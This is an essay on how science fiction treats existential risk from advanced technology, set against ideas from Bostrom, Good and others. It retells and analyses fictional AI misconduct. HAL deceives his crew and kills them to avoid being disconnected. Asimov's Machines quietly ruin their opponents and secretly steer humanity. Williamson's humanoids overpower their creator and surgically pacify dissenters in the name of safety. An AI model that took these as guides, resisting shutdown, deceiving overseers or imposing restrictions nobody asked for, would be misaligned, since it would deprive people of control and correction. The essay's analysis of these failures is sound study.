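# Science fiction and the existential risks and rewards of advanced technology

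## What are existential risk and reward, and why look for them in fiction?

Science fiction depicts a world that differs from the real one because of some invention, discovery or event that science could in principle explain. Since Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), many of its best-known works have been about people who make something more powerful than themselves. Robert Heinlein wrote about a computer that helps a colony on the Moon win its independence. Stanley Kubrick filmed a spaceship computer that kills most of its crew, Douglas Adams invented a computer that spends seven and a half million years answering a question nobody had clearly defined, and in the *Terminator* films a defence network starts a nuclear war. Philosophers and computer scientists took up the same subject later. They ask how likely a new technology is to destroy humanity or to improve human life beyond anything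 in history, and what people can do about either. Their vocabulary helps to distinguish stories about the fate of humanity from stories about danger to a few people, such as a spaceship's crew.

### Existential risk and existential reward

The term existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described dangers by their scope (how many people they affect), their intensity (how badly they affect each person) and their probability. For example, a stolen car is personal in scope and endurable in intensity, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. He called a danger existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

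People can survive an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's four classes show. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, humans live on but can never develop into anything more. In a shriek, they do develop further, but reach only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value. A quiet novel about decline can therefore depict an existential catastrophe as much as a film full of explosions can, while a novel about a terrible conventional war may not, if the survivors can rebuild. *Calamity Theory*, a critical book on the subject, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because it puts suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that an endurable disaster is not therefore acceptable or minor. Still, the book has a point about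 emphasis, because the scheme ranks disasters by whether humanity can recover, and a reader who forgets this will think it ranks them by how horrific they are.

In this scheme, probability means the best estimate available at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that its test might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody knew that in 1945. By the same standard, old science fiction can portray a real risk even if later science shows that the disaster could not have happened.

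The upside got its name from work on a problem in defining existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagined a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since it is the kind of event people should strive to avoid. But if it counts as one and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss turns out to have been temporary. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

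Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 2 per cent. If freedom was certain before the coup, expected value falls from 100 to 2 when the regime takes over. If the last way out then closes, it falls from 2 to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If people break free instead, it rises from 2 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large rise of this kind an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of one an existential hope. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it in an essay about stories to describe the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the idea as a natural inverse, meaning events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. Existential reward is the lasting and very large improvement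 in humanity's prospects that such an event brings.

Existential risk and reward are hard to separate. Bostrom measures loss against the best that humanity could have become, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that by this measure, failing to reach a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Permanently refusing a dangerous technology can therefore also deprive humanity of its best future.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

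A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The classic reason for expecting one to arrive abruptly comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who later advised Kubrick on *2001*. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good remarked that this point was seldom made outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

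Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and built on Good's idea, acknowledges that many people have since questioned this. The outcome depends largely on how much each round of improvement yields. If every machine designs a successor that is better by the same proportion, and each round takes no longer than the last, ability grows without limit. If each gain is half the size of the one before, such as 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, the total never exceeds 20 and improvement levels off. Good's definition doesn't settle which case applies, because it describes what the first machine can do but not how hard the next step is.

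In a 1959 lecture for IBM, he had already named both possible outcomes, utopia and the extermination of the human race. He said the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Two further terms describe how that could go wrong.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its makers or users intended. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. This happens because its makers mistakenly turned a subgoal (get more computing power) into a supreme goal, not because the machine is malicious. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace a system they made. Either can occur alone. A misaligned machine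 does limited harm if people can switch it off. If they can't switch off a machine that does exactly what they want, they may not notice a problem until they want something else. The solar-system disaster requires both misalignment and loss of control, plus Bostrom's explicit assumption that a large intellectual advantage would give the machine the power to act on its goals.

### What a story adds to an argument

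Bostrom's illustration is a few lines long, and its one human character appears only to be killed. A novelist who spends three hundred pages on the same idea has to say who asked the question, who paid for the machine, and who first noticed what was happening.

The literary scholar Darko Suvin gave an influential account of how this works in *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction* (1979). He argued that science fiction depends on a novum, Latin for "new thing", which is absent from the author's own world, such as a thinking machine. The author makes this one change and traces its consequences through people's lives, using reasoning that a reader can check. The novelist Philip K. Dick made a similar argument in a passage that the forum post *The school of science fiction* reproduces. He thought science fiction needs a distinct new idea, so advanced technology alone does not make a space adventure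 science fiction, and a story set in the present may qualify. Dick also required the invented society to start from the one we know; he called it "our world dislocated by some kind of mental effort".

That requirement makes fiction useful in a way that Good's paper is not. Good deals with the hardest part of his subject in one word, "docile". A novelist has to write the scene in which somebody gives the machine an order, decide how the machine understands it, and then show what years of being obeyed do to the person giving orders. The scene may be wrong, but it exposes assumptions hidden in the word "docile", and readers with no training in logic or computing can argue about it.

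*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) makes the related argument that fiction lets the public reason about frightening scenarios. People can then dismiss unfounded fears, while fears considered too far-fetched to discuss elsewhere may gain credibility. The essay also acknowledges that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications of AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish imagination, meaning what people can envision, from expectation, meaning what they think likely. A good novum enlarges the imagination, but it is much more doubtful whether it should change anyone's expectations, given what Bostrom calls good-story bias, the habit of judging futures likely because they resemble entertaining stories.

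### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works about imagined intelligent machines for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They included both fiction and non-fiction, of any genre. Their references include Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, *WALL·E* and Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, as well as Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and a consultancy's publication on robots in health care. Cave and Dihal found four hopes in these works, each paired with a fear. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal restate the pairs and give their scope as Anglophone Western narratives, so the scheme offers little evidence of how a Japanese or Nigerian reader grew up imagining machines.

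| Hope | What people want from the machine | Fear | How the hope goes bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer, healthier lives, through personalised medicine and new drugs | Inhumanity | In pursuit of a longer life a person becomes more machine than human and loses their identity |
| Ease | Freedom from drudgery | Obsolescence | Being free from work becomes being out of work |
| Gratification | Pleasure in the time this frees, including a perfect companion | Alienation | People come to prefer machines to one another |
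| Dominance | Power over others, as a means to protect the good life | Uprising | The power turns on the people who built it |

The hopes form a sequence. Someone who expects to live long wants to be free of drudgery, then wants something pleasant to do with the time, and finally wants to defend that way of life. Whether each hope turns into its corresponding fear depends on control of the technology.

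Ease shows how a reward can turn into a risk. A firm gives a machine the work that nobody enjoys. Watching the machine is also work, so the owners give it more discretion and stop checking it. A generation later, the people who knew how to do the job have retired, and nobody has trained replacements. Someone with a secure income and plenty to do would see this as a post-scarcity society, in which machines produce so much that nobody needs to work to live well, while someone whose income or standing came from the work would see it as obsolescence. People have lost the ability to take the work back, without any revolt or breakdown, and they may not find out until they try. E. M. Forster imagined an extreme case in *The Machine Stops* (1909), where people live alone in underground rooms while a vast Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. When it begins to fail, nobody understands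 it well enough to repair it.

Dihal offers a more general explanation in a Cambridge lecture, arguing that the hopes require machines with humanlike qualities, which also give the machines the autonomy to refuse to fulfil them. This fits the hope for dominance and the fear of uprising very well, because a weapon clever enough to outwit any enemy could also outwit its owner. It fits the hope for ease less well, since Forster's Machine never refuses a request.

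The fears also differ in scale. In Bostrom's terms, a man who prefers an artificial companion to his neighbours suffers a personal and endurable harm. It becomes existential, a "whimper", only if nearly everyone does the same and nobody can reverse it. An uprising that kills everyone is a "bang". Dominance can be a catastrophe even when it works. A ruler whose machines monitor everything and never disobey has fulfilled his own hope by building what everyone else fears, the totalitarian regime of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example. So it matters whose hope a story is about, a question that *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* explores through a gendered reading of Cave and Dihal's scheme.

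### Frankenstein and Butler's machines

In its findings from workshops on AI narratives, the Royal Society traces imagined intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has servants made of gold. Two nineteenth-century authors shaped how modern fiction treats the subject, but they disagreed about where the danger lies.

In *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein assembles a body and brings it to life, then runs away because he cannot bear the sight of it. The creature, left alone, learns to speak by spying on a family. They drive him away when he shows himself, and after that he begins to kill. He promises Victor that if he is given a companion of his own kind, the two of them will leave human society for good. Victor agrees, but destroys the half-finished female because he fears the pair might have children and make the existence of mankind "a condition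 precarious and full of terror". This is a worry about existential risk, and Victor acts on it knowing almost nothing about how likely it is. The creature murders Victor's closest friend and his bride in revenge.

Popular retellings of *Frankenstein* leave out Victor's desertion of his creature. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune* magazine, lists the creature who "tortured and destroyed his creator" among humanity's ancient fears of its own devices. In Shelley's novel, Victor's experiment succeeds, but he then declines to name, teach or look after the creature. The novel leaves open whether a kinder maker would have had a gentler creature. The creature insists that misery made him a fiend, but he has a motive to excuse his crimes.

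Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* warns that machines will come to rule people, even without a bad maker or an angry creature. Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he sent it to the *Press* of Christchurch, which printed it under the name Cellarius on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Butler wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of a great steamship at a speed no animal or plant can match. He compared this process to natural selection, because people keep and improve the most useful machines while the rest die out, as clocks might one day die out because of watches. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for the human race. Eventually, he predicted, people would be to machines what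 horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their young, and he thought people might even be better off.

In Butler's letter, humans lose control to machines through thousands of sensible purchases, without any cruelty. This requires no intelligence explosion, because humans design all the machines. Butler recommended immediate war to the death against every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since the letter ends by offering its subject "gratis" to the local philosophical society.

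Butler enlarged the letter for another paper in 1865, and then, in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), imagined a country that had acted on its argument. A traveller learns that the Erewhonians destroyed their advanced machines about five hundred years earlier, after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines", which the novel reproduces. Its writer concedes that present machines are harmless and have little or no consciousness, but he points out that a mollusc has not much consciousness either, and minds have since developed from such beginnings. He fears the speed of the change and wants it checked "while we can still check it".

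The treatise's Erewhonian writer answers two objections. The first is that machines cannot reproduce. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bee either, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. The second is that people must remain the masters, because a machine that stops serving them dies out. He replies that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to see, and that if every machine and all knowledge of machinery vanished at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. The second reply is stronger because it rests on a dependence that his readers could check against their own lives, while the first rests on an analogy. Butler also has a rival Erewhonian answer that machines are extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer arm. If he is right, machines extend people's bodies and there is no second race to fear.

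The Erewhonians sided with the treatise and fought a civil war over it that is said to have killed half of them. Butler notes that the anti-machinists won using every modern weapon they could get, and that they invented several new ones during the war. The Erewhonians then banned the machines they had destroyed. If such a ban held forever, the result would be what Bostrom calls a crunch, in which human life continues but its potential is lost.

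## Can orders and rules keep a more capable machine under control?

The Erewhonians kept control by giving up their machines. In most later stories, people keep the machines and control them with instructions, which is what anyone would try first with a real one. Isaac Asimov gave his robots a short list of ranked rules. Jack Williamson's humanoids have one purpose that nobody can alter, and in *2001: A Space Odyssey* the computer HAL has orders to carry out a mission and keep a secret. Each instruction looks sensible when it is given, and the writers worked out the consequences in enough detail for a reader to find where it goes wrong.

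### The robot that ran in circles

Asimov, an American writer who had trained as a chemist, was tired of stories in which a robot turns on its maker. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay that contrasts his robots with Williamson's, reports that he put this fear down to ignorance and superstition, with the self-interest of the rich and powerful behind them. He expected engineers to build safeguards into robots, as they do into other dangerous tools. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, spelled those safeguards out for the first time. They are the Three Laws of Robotics, and each gives way to the ones above it:

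1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break either law above.

Much of the effect of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics comes from their ranking. If obedience came first, anyone could order a robot to commit murder. If self-preservation came above obedience, a robot would refuse the dangerous jobs that people most want to hand over.

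In *Runaround*, two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to Mercury to reopen a mining station. The photocell banks that protect them from the Sun are failing, and they need a kilogram of selenium to repair the banks. Donovan sends their one modern robot, Speedy, to a pool of it seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and radio fixes show him circling the pool. When the men ride out to him on two clumsy older robots, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan at them and runs off.

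Powell finds the cause by going through the laws. In a robot's brain each law produces a "potential", a push whose strength varies with the circumstances. Donovan thought the job was routine and gave his order casually, so the push towards the pool was weak. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so his makers had strengthened his Third Law, and he avoids danger more than other robots do. Near the pool he is in danger from volcanic carbon monoxide, which attacks iron and grows thicker as he approaches. At a certain distance the two pushes cancel out. Speedy follows the line along which they are equal, and the conflict disables enough of his brain to make him act like a drunk.

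We can illustrate how the two causes combine with invented numbers. Suppose the danger pushes an ordinary robot back with a strength of 8 at the pool, falling by 1 for every mile away from it, and a casual order pushes the robot forward with a strength of 10. The robot reaches the pool because 10 is more than 8. If the Third Law is twice as strong, the danger pushes back with a strength of 16 at the pool, falling by 2 a mile, so a robot under the same casual order stops three miles away, where 16 − 6 = 10. An urgent order with a strength of 20 would have taken even Speedy to the pool.

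As worded, the Third Law requires a robot to put any order, however casual, ahead of its own safety. Speedy's brain instead weighs the two against each other, so a strong drive for self-preservation can cancel a weak drive to obey. The factory has built a robot that differs slightly from the one the law describes, but the difference does no harm until a weak order sends the robot into serious danger.

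The men first try to frighten Speedy out of his circle. The old robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind him, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat, and he runs from the gas towards the men. When the gas drifts away he goes back, because they have only moved the point of balance. Powell decides that only the First Law is strong enough to break the balance, so he walks into the sunlight, too far to return alone, and calls for help. The old robot he rode out on moves first. Its makers had forbidden it to walk without a rider, and Powell orders it to stop, but it keeps coming because he is in danger. Speedy finally recovers his wits and carries Powell into the shade.

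The First Law saves Powell's life, but it also stops him from deciding for himself whether to risk it. He is sane and has a good reason for taking the risk, yet he can't make the old robot leave him alone.

### From protecting a person to governing humanity

Asimov returned to this difficulty in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Scientists at a space base work near gamma radiation, which is harmless to them in short doses but destroys a robot's brain. Robots keep rushing in to rescue them and are destroyed. The manufacturer therefore supplies a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to injure people but no longer obliges them to prevent harm. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man without breaking the law, because it would know it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to catch it. The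 shortened law stops robots from interfering with the risks people choose to take, but it also allows them to kill.

Asimov (1950) collected nine of the stories in *I, Robot* as Calvin's memories. At the start, she tells a young reporter that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are". She assumes he sees them as things that people made and can destroy if necessary, and she scorns that view. By the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", it is doubtful that people could still destroy them.

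That story takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines manage the world economy, one for each region. They should not make mistakes, yet a steel firm produces too much and a canal falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of a movement opposed to the Machines, some with important posts in industry, are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement. Calvin tells him that the Machines already allow for the disobedience and have arranged the small failures so that these opponents lose their posts.

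She reasons from the First Law. A Machine serves everyone, so its First Law must cover humanity as a whole. Humanity now depends on the Machines, so whatever damages them damages humanity. The Machines must therefore protect themselves, and self-preservation, once the last of a robot's duties, is now part of the first. They still do as little harm as they can, and nobody dies, but a few people lose their careers for opposing the government of the world by computers, without ever learning why.

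Byerley is horrified. Calvin is not, because she thinks people never controlled their future anyway: economic forces they didn't understand pushed them into slumps and wars. She is partly right, but the Machines differ from those forces because they can identify the people who oppose them and remove them from their jobs. People can learn to manage an economic force, at least in part, but the Machines learn to manage people. Calvin adds that the Machines will not reveal what future they are steering towards. Even if that future is an existential reward, humanity cannot check that it is good and could not refuse it.

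In *Robots and Empire* (1985) Asimov made the enlarged rule explicit. Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, place a Zeroth Law above the other three: a robot must not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. Giskard sees that this law is hard to apply, because a robot can point to a human being and judge whether he is hurt, but "humanity" is an abstraction. He still applies it, allowing a plot to make the Earth slowly radioactive to go ahead because he judges that people will then leave and settle the Galaxy. The strain of not knowing whether he is right destroys his brain. Daneel survives, and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) he turns out to have secretly guided human history for thousands of years.

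A robot applying the First Law has to notice that someone is about to be hurt, whereas one applying the Zeroth Law has to forecast centuries of history. It then has to act on that forecast against people who disagree, so protecting humanity at that scale is in practice the same as governing it.

### Could anyone write the laws down?

Later critics argue that engineers could not build the Three Laws into a machine because nobody can say exactly what the words mean. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni based a paper about software on the First Law. They asked how to define "harm" formally, how a program could check its plans for harm quickly enough to be practical, how it should settle a conflict between avoiding harm and doing its job, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. They gave technical answers to some of these questions, but for programs that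 handle files, not people.

"Harm" in Asimov's First Law cannot include every injury, because surgeons cut patients open to save them. But if it covered only bodily injury, a robot would be free to ruin a man in other ways. A broader definition also causes problems, as Asimov showed in "Liar!" (1941). A mind-reading robot finds that the truth hurts people's feelings, counts this as harm, and tells everyone what they want to hear. The lies hurt them more. When Calvin makes the robot see that it will cause pain whether it speaks or stays silent, it breaks down permanently. The law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, but somebody is always coming to harm somewhere, so a robot that took this clause literally would never have time for its other work.

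A rule about human beings depends on how the machine defines "human being." In ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a manufacturer wants robots that can tell a responsible adult's order from a child's or a criminal's, so it asks two advanced robots how to judge this. They decide to consider the quality of a person's mind and disregard the body, and they conclude that by this standard they are the best human beings they know.

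Asimov's defenders reply that these objections repeat the plots of his own stories. Asimov himself wrote in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that he was relieved the laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with stories. So it is a mistake to present the laws as a naive proposal that someone has since refuted.

Asimov nevertheless thought the approach was basically sound. In a 1981 magazine article he called the laws the only way rational people could deal with robots, and compared them to the ordinary requirements for a good tool, which should be safe, do its job and last. Most of his early stories end with an engineer finding and fixing the fault, as Powell does. They assume that someone who understands the machine will be present and that the machine will let that person correct it, an assumption Williamson dropped.

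### Guarded from all harm

"With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, which had also printed *Runaround*. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a new shop full of small, black, graceful machines called humanoids. They exist to "Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", a rule they call the Prime Directive. A single brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all.

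The humanoids take over without breaking a law, by offering every household a free trial and asking the owners to sign over their property in return for permanent service. Underhill's customers want their money back, one of his salesmen resigns because he no longer needs to work, and the bank calls in his loans. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid police officer catches up with him and politely tells him that driving is too dangerous for people, and that the town will need no police once "every human being is completely supervised".

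The humanoids then enforce the rules in Underhill's home. He can't open his own doors or turn on his bath taps, in case somebody falls out of a window or drowns. His son loses his football and skates, and when Underhill sarcastically asks about wooden blocks, he learns that they are too hard and might splinter. His wife Aurora, who adored the humanoids at first, has to give up her cooking, needlework, car and sweets, and then her novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. His daughter is allowed to keep her violin, but she stops playing because she will never be as good as the machine that teaches her.

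Aurora's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. His work in physics had led to a weapon that devastated his planet, and he wanted machines that no general or politician could misuse. So he made the Prime Directive the foundation of the central brain and protected it from all human interference. Years later, he saw what life under the humanoids was like and tried to change the Directive, but they stopped him because the protection against human interference applied to him too.

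Sledge's humanoids never malfunction. They perfectly obey the Directive, not the people around them, and their prohibitions follow from it because almost everything people do carries some risk. A driver accepts a small chance of death because he likes driving or wants to get somewhere, but a machine ordered to protect him from harm has no reason to accept any risk it can remove. The old androids had to leave most things to people because they lacked the ability, whereas the humanoids can do everything and so need make no exceptions. Their rule would have been harmless in a stupid machine, but it becomes more oppressive as they become more capable.

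The humanoids say they exist to increase happiness as well as safety, which ought to limit how much they restrict people. But they can restrict people and still make them happy, by using drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery on anyone who remains unhappy. A man once came to shoot Sledge and set people free. The humanoids operated on him, and when Sledge next saw him, he was smiling and said that he liked them. A machine that can make anyone content in a padded room can take away his car without reducing happiness by its own measure. The humanoids also lose their best source of information, because they treat complaints as symptoms rather than as evidence that they have gone wrong.

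The machines know that Sledge never meant this, because he makes it plain to them. But he himself arranged for his wishes to have no authority over the Directive.

Sledge needed to be able to revise the Prime Directive as well as write some freedom into it. He did give himself some freedom by ordering the humanoids never to touch him or interfere with him unless he asked, but they respect this only while he poses no threat to the Directive. When he tried to change it, they overpowered him and sent him into exile, and when he came back with weapons, they seized his ship. Now he and Underhill aim a home-made weapon at Wing IV from the garage apartment. It fails, and a humanoid walks in and takes it apart, explaining that his freedom is subordinate to the Prime Directive. If Sledge had ranked freedom above safety, the machines would have had to stand by while people fought the wars he built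 them to prevent. The right balance must lie somewhere between the two, and he could have found it only by trying one version, seeing how people lived under it, and changing it. But the protections he built to keep bad men from changing the Directive also kept him from changing it.

At the end, the humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill hastily assures the one driving his car that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation. Reviewing *The Humanoids*, Williamson's sequel novel, Kirkus Reviews describes the result as a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new" and finds the sequel more hopeful. Because the humanoids ban nearly everything, the original story ends in what Bostrom calls a crunch, the same stunted survival that Butler's Erewhonians risked by banning machines.

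### HAL's secret

Kubrick wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke and took advice from working scientists. In the film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery One* on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL talks, plays chess, and watches the crew through cameras all over the ship. He tells a television interviewer that no computer of his type has ever made a mistake.

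Later HAL asks Bowman whether anything about the mission, such as its secrecy, seems odd to him. Bowman guesses that HAL is testing him for a psychological report. HAL agrees, and a moment later announces that a part in the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman brings the part in, and tests find nothing wrong. Mission Control reports that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL has made an error. HAL blames human error and suggests putting the part back to see whether it fails.

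The astronauts shut themselves in a space pod, where HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect him if he is wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes outside to replace the part, HAL takes control of Poole's pod and uses it to attack him, sending him tumbling into space. Bowman takes another pod to fetch the body, leaving his helmet behind, and while he is away HAL switches off the life support of the three sleepers. HAL then refuses to let Bowman back in, saying that he knows the astronauts planned to disconnect him and that the mission is too important to put at risk.

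Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he can work by hand. He goes to HAL's memory room and pulls out the modules one by one, while HAL apologises for some poor decisions, says he is afraid, and finally sings a song he learned when he was new. A recorded briefing then plays, revealing that the ship is following a radio signal from an alien object and that HAL alone knew this during the voyage. Bowman flies on, and the film reaches its mysterious ending without anyone telling him why HAL did it.

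Clarke explains HAL's errors in the novel he published the same year. HAL exists to handle information truthfully, but his orders are to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men he works with every day. The strain makes him commit errors that he can't recognise. They concern the antenna because Earth monitors him through it, and he has come to dread that scrutiny. When the men threaten to disconnect him, he takes it for death, since he has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again. Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) and the film of it (1984) confirm this explanation. In the film, HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, complains that people who find it easy to lie had told HAL to lie, and HAL didn't know how. HAL tries to kill the crew because, with nobody left to deceive, he could obey both orders.

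None of this is in Kubrick's film, so a viewer may reasonably prefer the simplest explanation, that HAL malfunctions. The part he says will fail turns out to be sound, and his twin computer concludes that he made an error. Kubrick leaned towards a version of this explanation when he told the interviewer Joseph Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility. A simple fault explains the false alarm well, but it poorly explains why HAL reads the crew's lips, waits until one man is outside, and then kills the three who are asleep.

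Self-defence explains the killings much better. HAL attacks nobody until he learns of the plan to disconnect him, and he says he could not allow it. He could have this motive without fearing death, because a computer ordered to complete a mission can't do so once it is switched off. In that sense, HAL's two stated reasons are the same. But nobody has threatened him when he reports the fault, so self-defence cannot explain how the trouble starts.

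HAL's conflicting orders can explain the false alarm in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and there is a hint of this in the film, because the alarm interrupts a conversation about the mission's secrecy. In the most convincing account, the secret starts HAL's breakdown and the threat of disconnection makes it deadly. Clarke comes close to saying this in his books. It is a good inference from the film alone, and Kubrick seems to have wanted it to be no more certain than that.

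Each of these readings implies a different remedy. If HAL malfunctioned, his makers should have tested him better. If he was defending himself, the crew needed an off switch he could not guard and a way to discuss using it without his overhearing. If his orders conflicted, his makers only needed to tell Bowman and Poole the truth. The film *2010* supports this last remedy. Its crew must abandon HAL to be destroyed and are afraid to tell him, but when Chandra does, HAL thanks him for the truth and carries out his final task.

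Asimov's First Law would have prevented HAL's murders, but his laws would not have resolved the conflict between two orders of equal rank from different people. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" also had nothing it was permitted to say, and it went mad without killing anyone.

### Danger without hatred

Nobody in these stories builds a machine that hates people. Speedy can't stop apologising once he is well, the humanoid that dismantles Sledge's weapon does so with "no malice or anger", and HAL stays courteous while he shuts Bowman out. They have little in common with the popular idea of Skynet, the hostile defence network of the *Terminator* films, and a maker who tested only for hostility would have passed all three as safe. The danger comes from their instructions. Speedy's order was given too lightly, the humanoids' duty to protect people had no limit, and HAL was entrusted with a secret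 although his makers had built him to be truthful. HAL is a partial exception on the malfunction reading, since a fault could have started his trouble whatever his orders were.

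## What happens when a weapon is too dangerous to own, or decides for itself?

HAL could kill five people at most, because he controlled only one ship. Nuclear weapons could destroy whole cities, and perhaps the whole species, and somebody or something has to decide when to use them. In Heinlein's *Solution Unsatisfactory* (1941), one honest man makes that decision, and the narrator still finds the result intolerable. Later writers gave the decision to machines: an automatic trigger, then a computer that rules by threats, and in the *Terminator* films a computer that tries to exterminate humanity.

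### A weapon with no defence

The Heinlein Archive's catalogue dates *Solution Unsatisfactory* to December 1940, a year before the United States entered the Second World War. The story's narrator, John DeFries, works for Clyde Manning, a congressman and retired colonel whom the army recalls to run a secret nuclear laboratory. Manning's physicists want to build a uranium bomb, but they can't make one weak enough to be useful or stable enough to carry. In another building, Estelle Karst is making radioactive materials for medicine. The water that cleans the dust out of her laboratory's air runs into Chesapeake Bay. DeFries works out that the water is killing fish there, and Manning realizes that the dust can be used as a weapon. By Christmas 1944 the laboratory has nearly ten thousand units of dust, each able to kill a thousand people.

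Any aircraft can drop the dust, and the crew doesn't need to aim. Nobody can burn it, neutralise it or clean it up, and a protective suit works only until the wearer takes it off to eat. Real scientists took the idea seriously. In October 1943 James Conant, Arthur Compton and Harold Urey sent a memo on radioactive weapons to General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project.

Manning reasons that if nobody can stop the dust, a country is safe only while no one else has it. But the secret can't last, because uranium is common and once the dust is used, every physicist will know what to look for. After that, he says, nations will be like men in a locked room, each with a loaded pistol and alive only because the others choose not to shoot. He considers killing everyone who knows the process, himself included, but drops the idea because somebody would rediscover the process. He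 concludes that the United States must use the dust first and then keep everyone else from having it.

The President shows the German ambassador what the dust does to a herd of cattle, and British bombers drop leaflets telling Germans to leave their cities. When Germany fights on, thirteen bombers scatter the dust over Berlin. Within a week everything there is dead, including the rats. Karst kills herself with the material she had developed to heal people.

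Manning's chief physicist estimates that a good laboratory could now work out the process in six weeks and make a dangerous amount of dust in another six. The cabinet argues over how to use a lead of about ninety days. The Secretary of State wants to keep the process secret and leave other countries alone, but it can't stay secret. The Secretary of the Navy recalls that people also expected poison gas and aeroplanes to make war impossible. Manning replies that this weapon is deadlier and easier to use and, above all, that there is no defence against it. Larner, the Secretary of Labor, proposes a democratic world government to control the dust. Manning's reply is the weakest part of his case because it is mostly contempt for the voters of other continents, though he makes one serious point, that a government whose members hate and distrust one another might only spread the weapon among them.

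Manning plans to ground every aircraft in the world outside the American army, including American airliners, and then to disarm every other nation. Larner calls this a military dictatorship over the whole world, and Manning agrees.

The President sends the ultimatum. The Eurasian Union, Heinlein's renamed Soviet Union, promises to comply, but the bombers it sends to be scrapped are carrying its own dust. The war that follows lasts four days and kills more than 800,000 people in Manhattan alone. The United States wins partly by luck, because one crew gets lost and dusts Ryazan instead of Moscow, and Ryazan has the only plant that makes the Eurasian dust.

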